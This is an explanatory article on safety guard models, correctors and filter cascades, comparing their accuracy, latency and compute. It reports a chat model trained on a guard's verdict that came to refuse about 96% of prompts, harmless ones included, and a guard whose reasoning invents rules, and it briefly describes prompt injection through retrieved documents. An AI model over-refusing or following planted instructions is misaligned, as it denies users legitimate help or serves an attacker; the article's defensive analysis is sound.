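Many guards are language models that write their verdict as text. One example is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba released in 2025 in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the guard's input contains a description of the task, a policy that defines nine categories of harm, the conversation, and the format for the verdict. The guard then writes a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category. When it checks an answer, it adds a line stating whether the base model refused. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, extracts these items from the output with regular expressions (search patterns for text).

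An operator who can see the guard's token probabilities can also compute a score from them. Suppose the guard assigns the landlord letter logits of 2 for "Safe", 1.5 for "Controversial" and 0.5 for "Unsafe". The probabilities are then 55%, 33% and 12%, and the written verdict is "Safe". Adding the probabilities of "Controversial" and "Unsafe" gives a score of 0.45, so a threshold of 0.4 blocks the letter and a threshold of 0.5 lets it through.

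Qwen3Guard also offers a simpler control, with a strict mode that treats controversial texts as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe. To create the controversial label, the Qwen Team trained guards on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made some more permissive than others. They labeled a text controversial when the stricter and more permissive guards disagreed. The label therefore marks texts whose verdict changes with a small change in the training data, and these may not be the texts people would argue about.

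If the guard blocks a prompt, the user normally sees a fixed refusal. Blocking an answer is harder because chat services usually display answers as the base model writes them. If the guard needs the complete answer, the service must either wait to display it or delete text that the user has already read. A guard that labels every token, such as Qwen3Guard-Stream, lets the service stop the answer partway through.

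To limit false alarms, the stream version flags an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row. If each harmless token had a 0.1% chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a 500-token answer would have a 39% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.05% chance of two in a row. Real errors tend to cluster, so the benefit is probably smaller. In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first flagged token fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe or controversial one. The user may already have read part of that sentence by then.

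### From Llama Guard to Qwen3Guard

Earlier moderation services, such as OpenAI's moderation API, used classifiers with one fixed output for each kind of harm. Meta's Llama Guard (2023) instead used a 7-billion-parameter language model with the list of harms in its prompt. Llama Guard 3 and 4 have 8 and 12 billion parameters, and other developers have released open guard models such as WildGuard and PolyGuard.

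The Qwen Team compared these guards on seven English datasets of prompts and seven of answers. The table below gives average F1 scores in percent. The report averages Qwen3Guard's scores using only the better mode on each dataset, so the strict and loose averages here are calculated from the report's scores for each dataset.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Prompts | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
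| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 79.4 | 70.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 75.9 | 67.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| PolyGuard | 7 | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 0.6 | 84.7 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 8 | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 8 | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, better mode for each dataset | 8 | 90.0 | 83.9 |

The headline score of 90.0 on prompts depends on the operator knowing which mode suits each dataset. When either mode is used for every dataset, the 8-billion-parameter guard scores slightly below PolyGuard on prompts. On answers, it beats the older guards in either mode. Even the smallest version does better on answers than guards more than ten times its size, though these are the developer's own measurements.

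The mode matters so much for prompts because the datasets follow different policies. On OpenAI's moderation set, which labels relatively few texts harmful, the 8-billion-parameter guard has an F1 score of 81.3 in loose mode and 68.8 in strict mode. On Aegis, a stricter dataset from Nvidia, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode. Qwen Team suggest that some datasets' policies allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others block them at the start. A guard can therefore have a low F1 score because it follows a different policy from the dataset's, even if it understands the text well.

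The language of the prompt also makes a large difference. On a multilingual set of prompts, WildGuard scores 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, but 74.8 and 43.5 in loose mode.

### Policies that the guard reads at run time

Qwen3Guard learned one list of harms from 1.19 million examples. The list puts threats under "unethical acts", and the definition doesn't mention lawful threats, such as a threat to go to court. A tenants' advice service might want to allow every letter that threatens a court claim, but it can't make that exception with Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes, because they apply to all controversial texts.

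Other guards take the rule as an input. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the models use reasoning to interpret a developer's policy when they classify content. The advice service could write a rule that letters may threaten lawful action but may not try to stop anyone from testifying. If the rule proved too loose, the service could edit it and use the new version on the next request without retraining the model.

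OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the two models by giving them several policies at once. A text counted as correct only if the model's labels matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model managed this for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. The general-purpose GPT-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, from which OpenAI built the larger guard model, scored 32.5%. The test is strict, since even a guard that applied each of seven policies correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all seven right for only 48% of texts.

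On standard tests, the flexible guards are no better than a much smaller guard with a fixed list. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scores an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat, while the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scores 81.3 and 82.8 in loose mode. The two developers used different instructions, so small differences mean little. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that its own guard takes a lot of time and computation. Developers using the guard can read its reasoning, which should help them correct a badly written policy. But OpenAI warns that this reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that differ from the policy the guard was asked to apply.

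A guard that reads policies therefore makes the most sense when the rules are unusual or change often. For a stable list of common harms, a guard trained on those harms takes less compute to run and is probably at least as accurate.

### Adapters for guard models

An operator can also change a guard by adding a low-rank adapter to it, as developers do with base models. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, used this method at Nvidia to teach Llama Guard a new list of 13 main categories and 9 rarer ones. Unlike Llama Guard's own list, the new one separates, for example, sexual content about minors from other sexual content. The team trained rank-16 adapters on 11,000 interactions labelled by people. Ambiguous cases were labelled "needs caution", so one adapter was trained to treat them as unsafe and another to treat them as safe.

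The table gives F1 scores.

| Version | Nvidia's own test set | ToxicChat | OpenAI's moderation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Adapter, "needs caution" is unsafe | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Adapter, "needs caution" is safe | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

On Nvidia's own test set, the stricter adapter raises the F1 score by 0.23, but the area under the precision-recall curve rises only from 0.930 to 0.941. Llama Guard therefore ranked the texts almost as well without the adapter. Most of the gain seems to come from flagging more texts, and an operator might get much of it by lowering Llama Guard's threshold for flagging. Ghosh and colleagues also tested the original Llama Guard with its own list of harms, not the new one, so their comparison doesn't separate the adapter's effect from the new list's. Annotators agreed only about 74% of the time, which limits how accurate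 any guard can appear on this data.

An adapter can also fit a guard to the weaknesses of one base model. Blocking requests for help with money laundering adds little protection if the base model already refuses them reliably, but another base model may answer them. Liang and Liao (2026), in *LS-Guard*, sent the same malicious prompts to six models, including GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral-7B. A jury of three other language models labelled the answers, which showed where each model fails. People who reviewed 100 of the labels judged 94.5% of them correct.

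The guard itself is Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one adapter that all six base models share and one extra adapter for each. When it checks text for a particular base model, every adapted matrix in the guard computes:

h = Wx + γ·Δ(shared)x + (1 − γ)·Δ(specific)x

Results were best with γ around 0.7, which gives the shared adapter 70% of its full strength and the model-specific one 30%. A training penalty on overlap between the adapters discourages them from learning the same thing. When a base model changes, the operator needs to retrain only the adapter specific to that model.

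LS-Guard's gains are modest. For GPT-3.5, it has an F1 score of 0.890, compared with 0.870 for AegisGuard, a guard that Nvidia trained on a later version of its dataset. For Claude, LS-Guard scores slightly lower than AegisGuard, at 0.960 compared with 0.969. Removing the specific adapters lowers LS-Guard's F1 score by about 0.02 to 0.03. Its advantage over AegisGuard is somewhat larger on outside datasets, at 0.01 to 0.04, but these tests covered only three of the six base models.

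In Liang and Liao's results, the F1 scores of five existing guards all fall by 6 to 7% from Claude to Qwen and then by about 7% from Qwen to Gemma, even though the guards range in F1 from about 0.1 to 0.25. Separate measurements would rarely produce such similar drops, and the paper doesn't explain them, so the comparisons for these three base models need to be repeated.

### Correctors

When a guard flags an answer as harmful, the operator can only replace it with a refusal. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate model that reads the prompt and the base model's answer, then writes a better answer. The team at Peking University trained versions with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters on about 50,000 examples. In each example, GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-Chat or a human annotator had revised the original answer, or left it unchanged if it already met the team's principles. The training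 loss is the same as for a safety adapter, except that Aligner's input includes the original answer as well as the prompt.

A corrector also has to learn when to leave an answer unchanged. Ji and colleagues therefore trained Aligner first to copy answers exactly, and then to correct them. Copying a good answer is easier than writing one, which helps a small corrector work with a much larger base model.

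The same 7-billion-parameter Aligner made 11 base models' answers to harm-related questions 23.8% more harmless and 21.9% more helpful on average. (The paper's abstract gives 68.9% for helpfulness, but that figure comes from tests of ordinary dialogue.) On two test sets, harmlessness rose by 47% and 71% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, but by only 2% and 4% for Llama-2-70B-Chat, which had a lot. On one of those sets, Aligner also made Llama-2-70B-Chat's answers 6.6% less helpful. Aligner sometimes adds information to answers that were too cautious, which a guard can't do.

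A trained corrector such as Aligner does not always improve answers more than asking the base model to criticise and revise its own. Ji and colleagues found that self-revision improved GPT-4's helpfulness by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% for Aligner, but its harmlessness by 15.3%, compared with 26.9% for Aligner. With a different revision prompt, Llama-2-13B-Chat improved its own harmlessness by 27.4%, compared with 19.5% for Aligner.

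Aligner reads a complete answer before rewriting it. *Stream Aligner* (2025) works one sentence at a time, copying good sentences and rewriting bad ones. The base model continues from the corrected text, so an early correction can steer the rest of the answer away from harm.

### A router with six correctors

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS*, published in September 2026 by a team from IBM and the University of California, Santa Cruz, builds a corrector from activated LoRA adapters, which avoid a second pass over the conversation. Six adapters cover violence, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour and harm in general, and a seventh, the router, chooses between them.

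Suppose the base model writes the threatening message to the witness. The engine adds the router's trigger after the message, and the router outputs either one of the six harms or "no harm". If it outputs "no harm", the user gets the original message. If it outputs "violence", the engine replaces the router's trigger with the trigger for the violence adapter, which writes a new answer. An operator can cover another harm by training one more adapter and retraining the router.

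The team trained and tested the system on three public datasets, BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, using the 2-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Granite 3.3. The router's F1 score was above 80% on all three datasets with both models. Among models prompted to do the same job without training for it, only the 12-billion-parameter Gemma came close, and only on SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA.

This score is an average weighted by how common each harm is, so it can hide poor results on rare ones. If one harm made up 90% of the answers and had an F1 score of 0.9, the average would be 0.83 even if the rest scored only 0.2. The reference labels came from a guard model, Granite Guardian, so the score measures agreement with that guard, even where the guard was wrong.

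Two judge models evaluated the corrections by comparing each new answer with the original harmful one. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge rated the new answer better. The table gives win rates on SafeRLHF for the 2-billion-parameter model, with Llama 70B as judge. "Untrained" means the ordinary Granite model, prompted to make the correction without an adapter.

| Harm | Untrained Granite | Single adapter, no router | Router and six adapters |
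|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Profanity | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Sexual content | 93 | 93 | 76 |
| Social bias | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| Unethical behaviour | 99 | 100 | 93 |
| Violence | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Average | 98.7 | 98.7 | 91.3 |

The untrained model corrects as well as the single adapters and better than the full system. The gap between the last two columns probably comes largely from the router, since an answer sent to the wrong adapter, or to none, is less likely to improve. The second judge, a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, also prefers the untrained model on SafeRLHF, by 94.0% to 90.7%, but prefers the full system on HarmfulQA, by 97.7% to 95.8%. The weakest results are for sexual content in BeaverTails, where the 8-billion-parameter system has a win rate of 49% with the Llama judge and 56% with the Mistral one.

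These results weaken the case for the six correction adapters. The untrained Granite model is the base model, so it could revise its own answer from the same cache if the engine added an instruction at the end. The evidence for the router is stronger. An operator could use the trained router to find harmful answers and the base model to rewrite them, but the team didn't test that combination.

A win rate is also an easy test to pass, because the new answer only has to be better than one already known to be harmful. The judges compared answers on the harm in question, so a refusal that ignored the user's question could win. Qwen Team ran into a similar problem when they trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model with Qwen3Guard's verdict as the only reward. Another guard rated all of the model's answers safe, but the model's refusal rate in non-reasoning mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. If that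 rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, 210 of which were harmless, the model must have refused more than 130 of the harmless ones. When the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and the same guard still rated 98.1% of answers safe.

The team measured delay in five-turn conversations, running the 2-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The router and a corrector ran after every answer. With activated adapters, the time to first token stayed constant, while with ordinary LoRA adapters it grew with the length of the conversation. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the two ordinary adapters have to process about 2,000 tokens after the first turn and 10,000 after the fifth, or 30,000 over all five turns. The team expects a speedup of 7 to 20 times, based on earlier work with activated LoRA rather than on its own timings.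 With either kind of adapter, a corrected answer takes longer because the model has to write two answers.

### Blocking compared with rewriting

When a guard wrongly blocks the landlord letter, the tenant knows something has gone wrong and can reword the request or write the letter without help. A corrector can leave a wrongly flagged letter unchanged. The IBM and Santa Cruz team's adapters are instructed to return nothing if they find no harm. If the router wrongly flags 3% of harmless answers and the corrector leaves four out of five of those alone, only 0.6% of harmless answers change. A guard with the same error rate would block all 3%.

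Users have a harder time noticing the remaining 0.6%, because they have no original to compare with. The operator could reduce this problem by marking corrected answers as edited or by offering the original for review when the harm is minor.

The training data affects how much a corrector changes. Aligner learned from revised versions of the original answers. The IBM and Santa Cruz team instead paired each harmful answer with a separate safe answer to the same prompt, or with the opening of a separate safe conversation. Training on such pairs does little to teach an adapter to keep the good parts of an answer, so it could replace a wrongly flagged letter with a completely different one. The team also took the answers to be corrected from the unsafe side of each dataset, so its win rates give little information about what happens to ordinary answers.

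When an answer is actually harmful, blocking it keeps all of the text from the user, while a corrected answer can still contain some of the harm. The router picks only one harm for each answer, so if the message to the witness contains both a threat and an ethnic insult, the violence adapter may remove the threat and leave the insult. The team acknowledges this limit and suggests that future versions could combine several correctors.

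A correction can also remove the offensive words without removing the danger. If the new message drops the threat of violence but still advises the witness to stay at home on the day of the trial, it serves the same purpose. A judge would probably prefer it to the original, so it would count as a win. A guard could check the corrected message and block it if it is still unsafe, but a guard that mainly detects violent language might be more likely to pass the polite version than the original.

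## How much delay and computation do the layers add?

Safety layers add delay, computation and memory use, and a layer that adds little of one can add a lot of another. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, not counting attention. An 8-billion-parameter base model therefore needs about 24 trillion operations to read a 1,000-token prompt and write a 500-token answer. If a guard model of the same size checks the prompt, then later checks the prompt and answer together, it processes 2,500 tokens. That takes about 40 trillion operations, two-thirds more than the base model needs. The user may still wait only a fraction of a second longer, because the guard mostly reads text, which is much faster than writing it token by token.

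If the guard keeps its KV cache from the first check, it processes only the 500 new tokens in the second, and the total falls to 24 trillion operations. A cascade, in which a low-compute filter selects what to send to the guard, can avoid much of the remaining computation.

A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token can run faster, but all of them have to be in memory. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) timed several candidate guards for Uber's customer-facing agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out requests. Qwen3-8B had a median delay of 170 ms, compared with only 95 ms for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The larger model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token, which keeps the delay down. At 8 bits per parameter, however, its parameters take up about 30 GB of memory, compared with 8 GB for Qwen3-8B. The fastest candidate,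 with 3 billion parameters, took 81 ms but approved only 49 to 67% of legitimate requests.

### The timing of one answer

Suppose a base model writes a 500-token answer, taking 100 ms to produce the first token and 20 ms for each one after that. A guard on a separate GPU takes 50 ms per check, and the base model keeps writing while the guard checks its output.

| Arrangement | First text appears | Answer complete | Number of checks |
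|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 ms | 10.08 s | 0 |
| Prompt check before generation | 150 ms | 10.13 s | 1 |
| Prompt check alongside generation | 100 ms | 10.08 s | 1 |
| Check on the whole answer | 10.13 s | 10.13 s | 1 |
| Check after every 32 tokens | 770 ms | 10.13 s | 16 |

A prompt check that runs alongside generation adds no delay here, since the guard finishes 50 ms before the first token is ready. If the guard flags the prompt, the engine cancels the answer and wastes only the work done so far. Running the check first avoids that waste but delays the answer to every prompt that passes. When harmful prompts are rare, running the check alongside generation is usually better if the operator has spare hardware. On a shared GPU, the guard and the base model compete for computing power and memory bandwidth, so both may slow down.

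The check on the whole answer also takes only 50 ms, but the user sees nothing for 10.13 seconds. It therefore adds 50 ms to the time until the full answer is ready, but about ten seconds to the time until the first words appear. The second delay is what matters to someone watching a chat window. If the answer is an email that an agent will send later, nobody is waiting for the first words, and the 50 ms figure is fair.

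Checking the output in 32-token chunks is a compromise. The first chunk is ready at 100 + 31 × 20 = 720 ms, and its check finishes at 770 ms. A new chunk then appears every 640 ms. The model generates 50 tokens a second, faster than most people read, so the user will rarely notice the gaps. If the base model had to stop during each check, though, the 16 checks would delay the end of the answer by 0.8 seconds.

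With smaller chunks, text appears sooner but the answer needs more checks. With 8 tokens per chunk, the first text appears at 290 ms and the answer needs 63 checks. With 2 tokens per chunk, the base model produces a chunk every 40 ms but the guard needs 50 ms to check one, so the guard falls further behind with each chunk.

Checking in chunks also adds computation if the guard rereads the answer from the start each time. For a 500-token answer checked every 32 tokens, the guard would process 32 + 64 + 96 + ... + 480 + 500 = 4,340 tokens instead of 500. A guard that keeps its KV cache between checks avoids this repetition.

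### What streaming gives up

Once text is on the user's screen, the operator can't recall it. If the operator holds back each chunk until the guard passes it, the user sees only text that looked harmless when it was checked. The first 32 tokens of the message to the witness might contain only a greeting and the date of the trial. If the threat comes in the next chunk, the guard can stop it, and the opening alone does little harm. A list of harmful suggestions is worse, because each item is useful by itself and the early ones may get through before the guard has enough evidence.

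*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that reads the base model's hidden states from four layers, selected anew for each token, and holds each token back until it has a score. In one example, a user asked for euphemisms to ridicule someone's weight. The filter flagged the answer at token 105 of 236, after the user had received four of the ten suggestions, and blocked the other six. A check on the whole answer could have blocked all ten.

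Streaming can also lower accuracy, since a filter that checks an answer repeatedly has more chances to raise a false alarm. Wei and colleagues adapted existing guards to a set of 1,000 test answers and ran them every ten tokens. The F1 score of Qwen3Guard's text-writing version fell from 93.4 on finished answers to 88.1 when an alarm at any point counted, and Llama Guard 4's fell from 92.4 to 85.5.

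Part of the difficulty is that training data usually has one label per answer. If every token of a harmful answer gets the label "harmful", the filter learns to flag harmless openings. On the same 1,000 answers, a version of ADTGuard trained this way wrongly flagged 137 of the 467 safe ones and missed 10 of the 533 unsafe ones.

To improve on this, the team adjusted the training labels using the filter's own scores from the previous pass through the data. If most of the rise in an answer's score came near the end, they lowered the harm labels on the earlier tokens. False alarms fell to 38, but misses rose to 31. The F1 score for streaming rose from 87.7 to 93.6, almost the same as on finished answers. On another dataset, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard-Stream scored higher than ADTGuard, 78.3 to 73.9. The score counts an alarm on the last token as a success, so it doesn't measure how much harmful text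 the user would have seen.

### What the published timings include

Wei and colleagues timed ADTGuard on Qwen3-8B with one Nvidia A800 GPU, running one request at a time with 1,000-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The filter added 2.33 ms per token and raised the total time from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 12.4%. The first token took 127.2 ms instead of 103.5 ms. In the worked example, a filter this fast would finish the answer at 11.3 seconds, more than a second later than a single check at the end, but the user would probably still prefer it because the first text would appear at about 124 ms.

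These timings exclude tokenization and network delay, and the base model ran without some common speed optimisations. If a faster engine needed 10 ms per token and the filter still took 2.33 ms, the overhead would be 23%, though the filter could probably be made faster too. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured only 3.5% overhead for ToRA, but they used custom GPU code and a much smaller base model, so the difference between the two percentages is weak evidence of which design is faster.

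Operators can reduce delay by designing the guard's task for speed, as Uber did. Its guard compares each request and each response with a list of what the agent is supposed to do, and writes a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of the guard's input is the same for every request, so the engine can reuse that part from the KV cache. Pal and colleagues report a median delay of 19 to 25 ms and a 90th-percentile delay of 57 to 61 ms at loads of 5 to 50 requests per second.

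These times are for one call to the guard on a single accelerator, which Pal and colleagues don't identify, and they exclude the network and the rest of the application. Each exchange needs two calls, one for the request and one for the response. Because the guard checks a response only once it is complete, the agent can't stream its answer, and the user has to wait for the whole text.

It is also unclear why the same model had a median delay of 95 ms when the team was choosing between candidates. The team credits its new serving system with a reduction of about 30%, which would bring the delay down to about 67 ms, still far above 25 ms. The prompts or hardware may have differed between the two tests.

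A much smaller model is not necessarily faster in practice. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a local prompt filter that uses a 33-million-parameter model to turn the prompt into a list of 384 numbers and a simple classifier to score them. Producing the numbers alone took 35 ms on a Tesla T4, an older and cheaper GPU. Uber's guard has about 900 times as many parameters but had a lower median delay, presumably because of its hardware and caching.

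The Reflex-Guard abstract combines results from two versions with different classifiers when it reports catching 95.9% of harmful prompts at 37.6 ms "end-to-end". The version that caught 95.9% took a median of 53 ms when Ahmed and colleagues timed the whole process. The 37.6 ms is the sum of two separately timed steps in the other version, which caught slightly fewer prompts. Timed as a whole, that version took a median of 42 ms and a mean of 55 ms.

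*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) reports the combined delay of three layers. The framework protects chatbots that look up documents before they answer, since those documents can contain hidden instructions to the model. One layer screens the user's message, another marks retrieved text as less trustworthy than the operator's instructions, and the last checks the answer before delivery. Together they added a median of 61.2 ms, cut the success rate of prompt injection attacks from 71.4% to 11.3%, and flagged 4.8% of harmless inputs. As with Uber's guard, the check on the answer can delay the first text by much more than 61.2 ms if the chatbot would otherwise stream. An operator could hide some of the delay by screening the user's message during the document search.

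### No added delay, but a second GPU

Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, measured three guards that added no delay at all. Their system uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The server can't read the user's prompt, the answer or even the guard's verdict, so it can't simply stop generation when the verdict is "harmful". It calculates the following instead, with all the values encrypted:

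returned text = g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal

Here g is 1 if the guard accepts the prompt and 0 if the guard rejects it. The server represents each token as a list of numbers, so it can multiply and add tokens. It adds random noise to refusals to hide any trace of the answer that remains when g is not exactly 0.

The test ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on one Nvidia H200 GPU and each guard on another. Each guard finished its check before the base model had finished a 200-token answer, so the guards didn't delay the complete answer. But a separate Llama Guard needed about 140 GiB of extra memory, nearly all of the second GPU's capacity. The server also has to generate an answer to every blocked prompt, because it has no access to the guard's decisions. With unencrypted text, an operator could cancel those answers early.

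Min and colleagues also ran Llama Guard and the base model together in the same encrypted data. This took no extra memory, but it halved the number of requests the server could handle at once, from 16 to 8. Another guard, JBShield, reads the base model's hidden states and needed only about 5 GiB, but it did not reduce the average attack success rate, which stayed at 11.0%. Llama Guard reduced the rate to 7.1%.

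The 140 GiB figure comes from the encryption, since an ordinary 8-billion-parameter guard takes about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter. The general finding applies to other systems better than the exact numbers do. A guard that runs alongside a slow process can avoid adding delay, but it still needs hardware. Min and colleagues measured the time to the complete answer, so their result doesn't show that a guard can run without delaying the first token of a streamed answer.

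### Serving adapters

A merged adapter adds no delay, while an unmerged one requires small extra matrix multiplications for every token. In Tran and Yu's measurements, these increased latency by 16% on a 16-bit model and 43% on a 4-bit one.

In the worked example, a 16% slowdown from an adapter would raise the time per token from 20 to 23.2 ms and make the answer finish about 1.6 seconds later. A 43% slowdown would make it finish 4.3 seconds later. A separate guard that reads the finished answer once adds only 50 ms to the total time and does not slow the base model. An adapter is still the better choice for a chat, because the text starts to appear almost at once and the adapter uses megabytes of memory, while a guard uses gigabytes. A gate can reduce this advantage. The gate in *CLEAR* needs a second pass over the prompt, which could nearly double the time to the first token.

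The engine has to load an adapter into GPU memory before using it. Copying an 80 MB adapter from main memory takes about 3 ms at 25 GB per second, a typical rate for a fast link to a GPU. From a disk that reads 2 GB per second, it takes 40 ms. An operator who uses a safety adapter on every request can keep it loaded, so the loading delay mostly affects customers' less popular task adapters.

Batching requests that use different adapters was once a bigger obstacle. A simple engine that can apply only one adapter at a time has to split a mixed batch into groups, which wastes much of the GPU's parallel computing power. In 2023, the research system Punica addressed this with a GPU routine that computes the products of many different adapters in one operation. S-LoRA, from the same year, kept its adapters in main memory, copied them to the GPU as requests needed them, and managed adapters and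 KV caches in one pool of GPU memory. Engines such as vLLM can now mix adapters in a batch too, but using many different adapters still slows decoding. In *LoRazor*'s measurements, a decoding step took more than twice as long with 128 different adapters in a batch as with 8.

A customer's request may need both a task adapter and the safety adapter. An engine that accepts only one adapter per request can still handle this, because two adapters fit exactly into one of higher rank:

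B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ = [B₁ B₂][A₁; A₂]

The semicolon means A₂ is stacked below A₁. Two rank-16 adapters become one of rank 32, with their scaling constants included in B₁ and B₂. The arithmetic per token is the same as for two separate adapters, but the engine does it in fewer operations. The operator has to prepare a combined file for each task adapter and rebuild them all whenever the safety adapter changes.

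Cached prompts take more memory than the adapters. An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values, so each adapter needs its own cached copy of a shared prompt opening. At 120 kilobytes per token, an opening of 8,192 tokens takes about 1 GB. With 20 adapters, the copies would take about 20 GB, more than the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits. Activated LoRA avoids both the copies and the repeated prefill.

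The same problem affects guards made from several adapters. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, trained four rank-8 adapters for Gemma-3n, a small Google model that accepts text, images and sound. Each adapter detects one of toxicity, sexism, privacy breaches or prompt injection (an attempt to plant instructions for the model). All four can share one copy of the base weights, but to get four verdicts on one text, the engine has to process the text four times, with four sets of keys and values. It can do this in one batch, which saves time but not computation.

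### Waiting for the slowest check

If four checks take 50 ms each, running them one after another takes 200 ms and running them in parallel takes 50 ms. In practice the times vary, and the system must wait for the slowest check before it can approve a text. Rare slow calls, known as tail delays, therefore matter more as the number of checks grows.

Suppose each check has a 1% chance of taking longer than 100 ms, and the delays are independent. With n parallel checks, the chance that at least one takes longer than 100 ms is:

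P(slow) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

It is 3.9% with 4 checks, 9.6% with 10 and 18.2% with 20. Typical waits get longer as well. For one call to Uber's guard, the 90th percentile is about 57 ms at best. If an operator ran seven such checks in parallel, all of them would finish within that time on only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of requests. The other 52% would take longer, compared with 10% for a single check.

Delays are often not independent. If the checks share an overloaded server, they tend to be slow on the same requests, so adding checks increases the share of slow requests by less than the formula predicts. But the extra checks also add to the load. Even with a single guard, Uber's slowest calls slowed more than its typical ones when traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests per second. The median delay rose by 6 ms, while the 99th percentile rose by 27 ms, from 77 to 104 ms.

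The gap between typical and slow calls was much larger in the Reflex-Guard test by Ahmed and colleagues. With the logistic regression classifier, the median was 41 ms and the 99th percentile was 326 ms, about eight times as long. They timed only 100 prompts, so the 99th percentile depends on the one or two slowest and could be very different in another run. They list uneven GPU scheduling and garbage collection (the periodic clearing of unused memory) among the overheads.

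If this filter ran alongside generation in the worked example, the median check would add no delay, since the first token takes 100 ms anyway. A 326 ms check would still delay the first token by 226 ms. Slow checks do less harm later in a streamed answer, when the user has earlier text to read. In an answer with 16 chunks, any of the guard's 16 checks could be slow, but a 326 ms check would delay its chunk by only 276 ms more than the usual 50 ms check.

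An operator can set a deadline, but then has to decide what happens when a check runs late. Passing the text unchecked can let harmful content through, while blocking it can cause a false refusal. If ten checks ran in parallel and each independently missed the deadline 1% of the time, almost a tenth of requests would have at least one late check.

Limiting input length also shortens the slowest calls. Uber's system rejects any guard prompt longer than 4,096 tokens before it reaches the GPU, which affects 2.1% of traffic. Pal and colleagues report that the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions in production, but that figure presumably leaves out most of these rejections. If a tenant pasted a 5,000-token lease into such a system and asked for a letter to the landlord, the system would reject the request even though it is harmless.

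## In what order should several filters run?

A cascade saves computation by running a compute-intensive filter only on the texts that a less intensive filter has flagged, although those texts take longer to check.

### The cost of a cascade

Let c₁ be the cost of running the cheap filter on one exchange, meaning a prompt and its answer, and let c₂ be the cost of running the costly filter. Let p be the share of exchanges that the cheap filter escalates to the costly one. Every exchange costs c₁, and a share p of them costs c₂ as well, so the average cost is:

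C = c₁ + p·c₂

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They measure p on harmless text only, because they assume that harmful requests are a negligible part of ordinary traffic. The cascade uses less compute than running the second filter on everything only if p is below 1 − c₁/c₂. For example, if the first filter needs a third as much compute as the second, it has to clear more than a third of the traffic for the cascade to save compute.

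Suppose the system blocks an exchange only if both filters flag it. Swapping the two filters doesn't change which exchanges get blocked, but it changes the cost. If the cheap filter costs 1 and flags 10% of traffic, and the costly one costs 3 and flags 0.1%, running the cheap filter first costs 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 per exchange. Running the costly filter first costs 3 + 0.001 × 1 = 3.001. Comparing the two sums in general gives a simple rule, which is to start with the filter that has the lower value of:

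cost / (1 − share flagged)

This is the compute the filter uses per exchange it clears, which here is 1.11 for the lighter filter and 3.003 for the heavier one. If the lighter filter flagged 80% of traffic, its value would be 5, and the operator would do better to run the heavier filter first.

The first filter, which uses less compute, can raise many false alarms because it escalates the exchanges it flags to the second filter instead of refusing them. If it flagged 10% of a million harmless exchanges and refused them, 100,000 harmless exchanges would be blocked. The second filter can clear nearly all of these, so each false alarm adds only c₂ and a short delay. A first filter that reacts to any threat might escalate the landlord letter, but the tenant would still get it if the second filter recognised the threat as lawful.

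The operator can therefore set a low threshold on the first filter, which uses less compute than the second, so that it misses fewer harmful exchanges. The second filter can't catch those misses because it never processes anything the first one clears. If the first filter catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches 93.1%. Even a perfect second filter could not raise the total above 98%.

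### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

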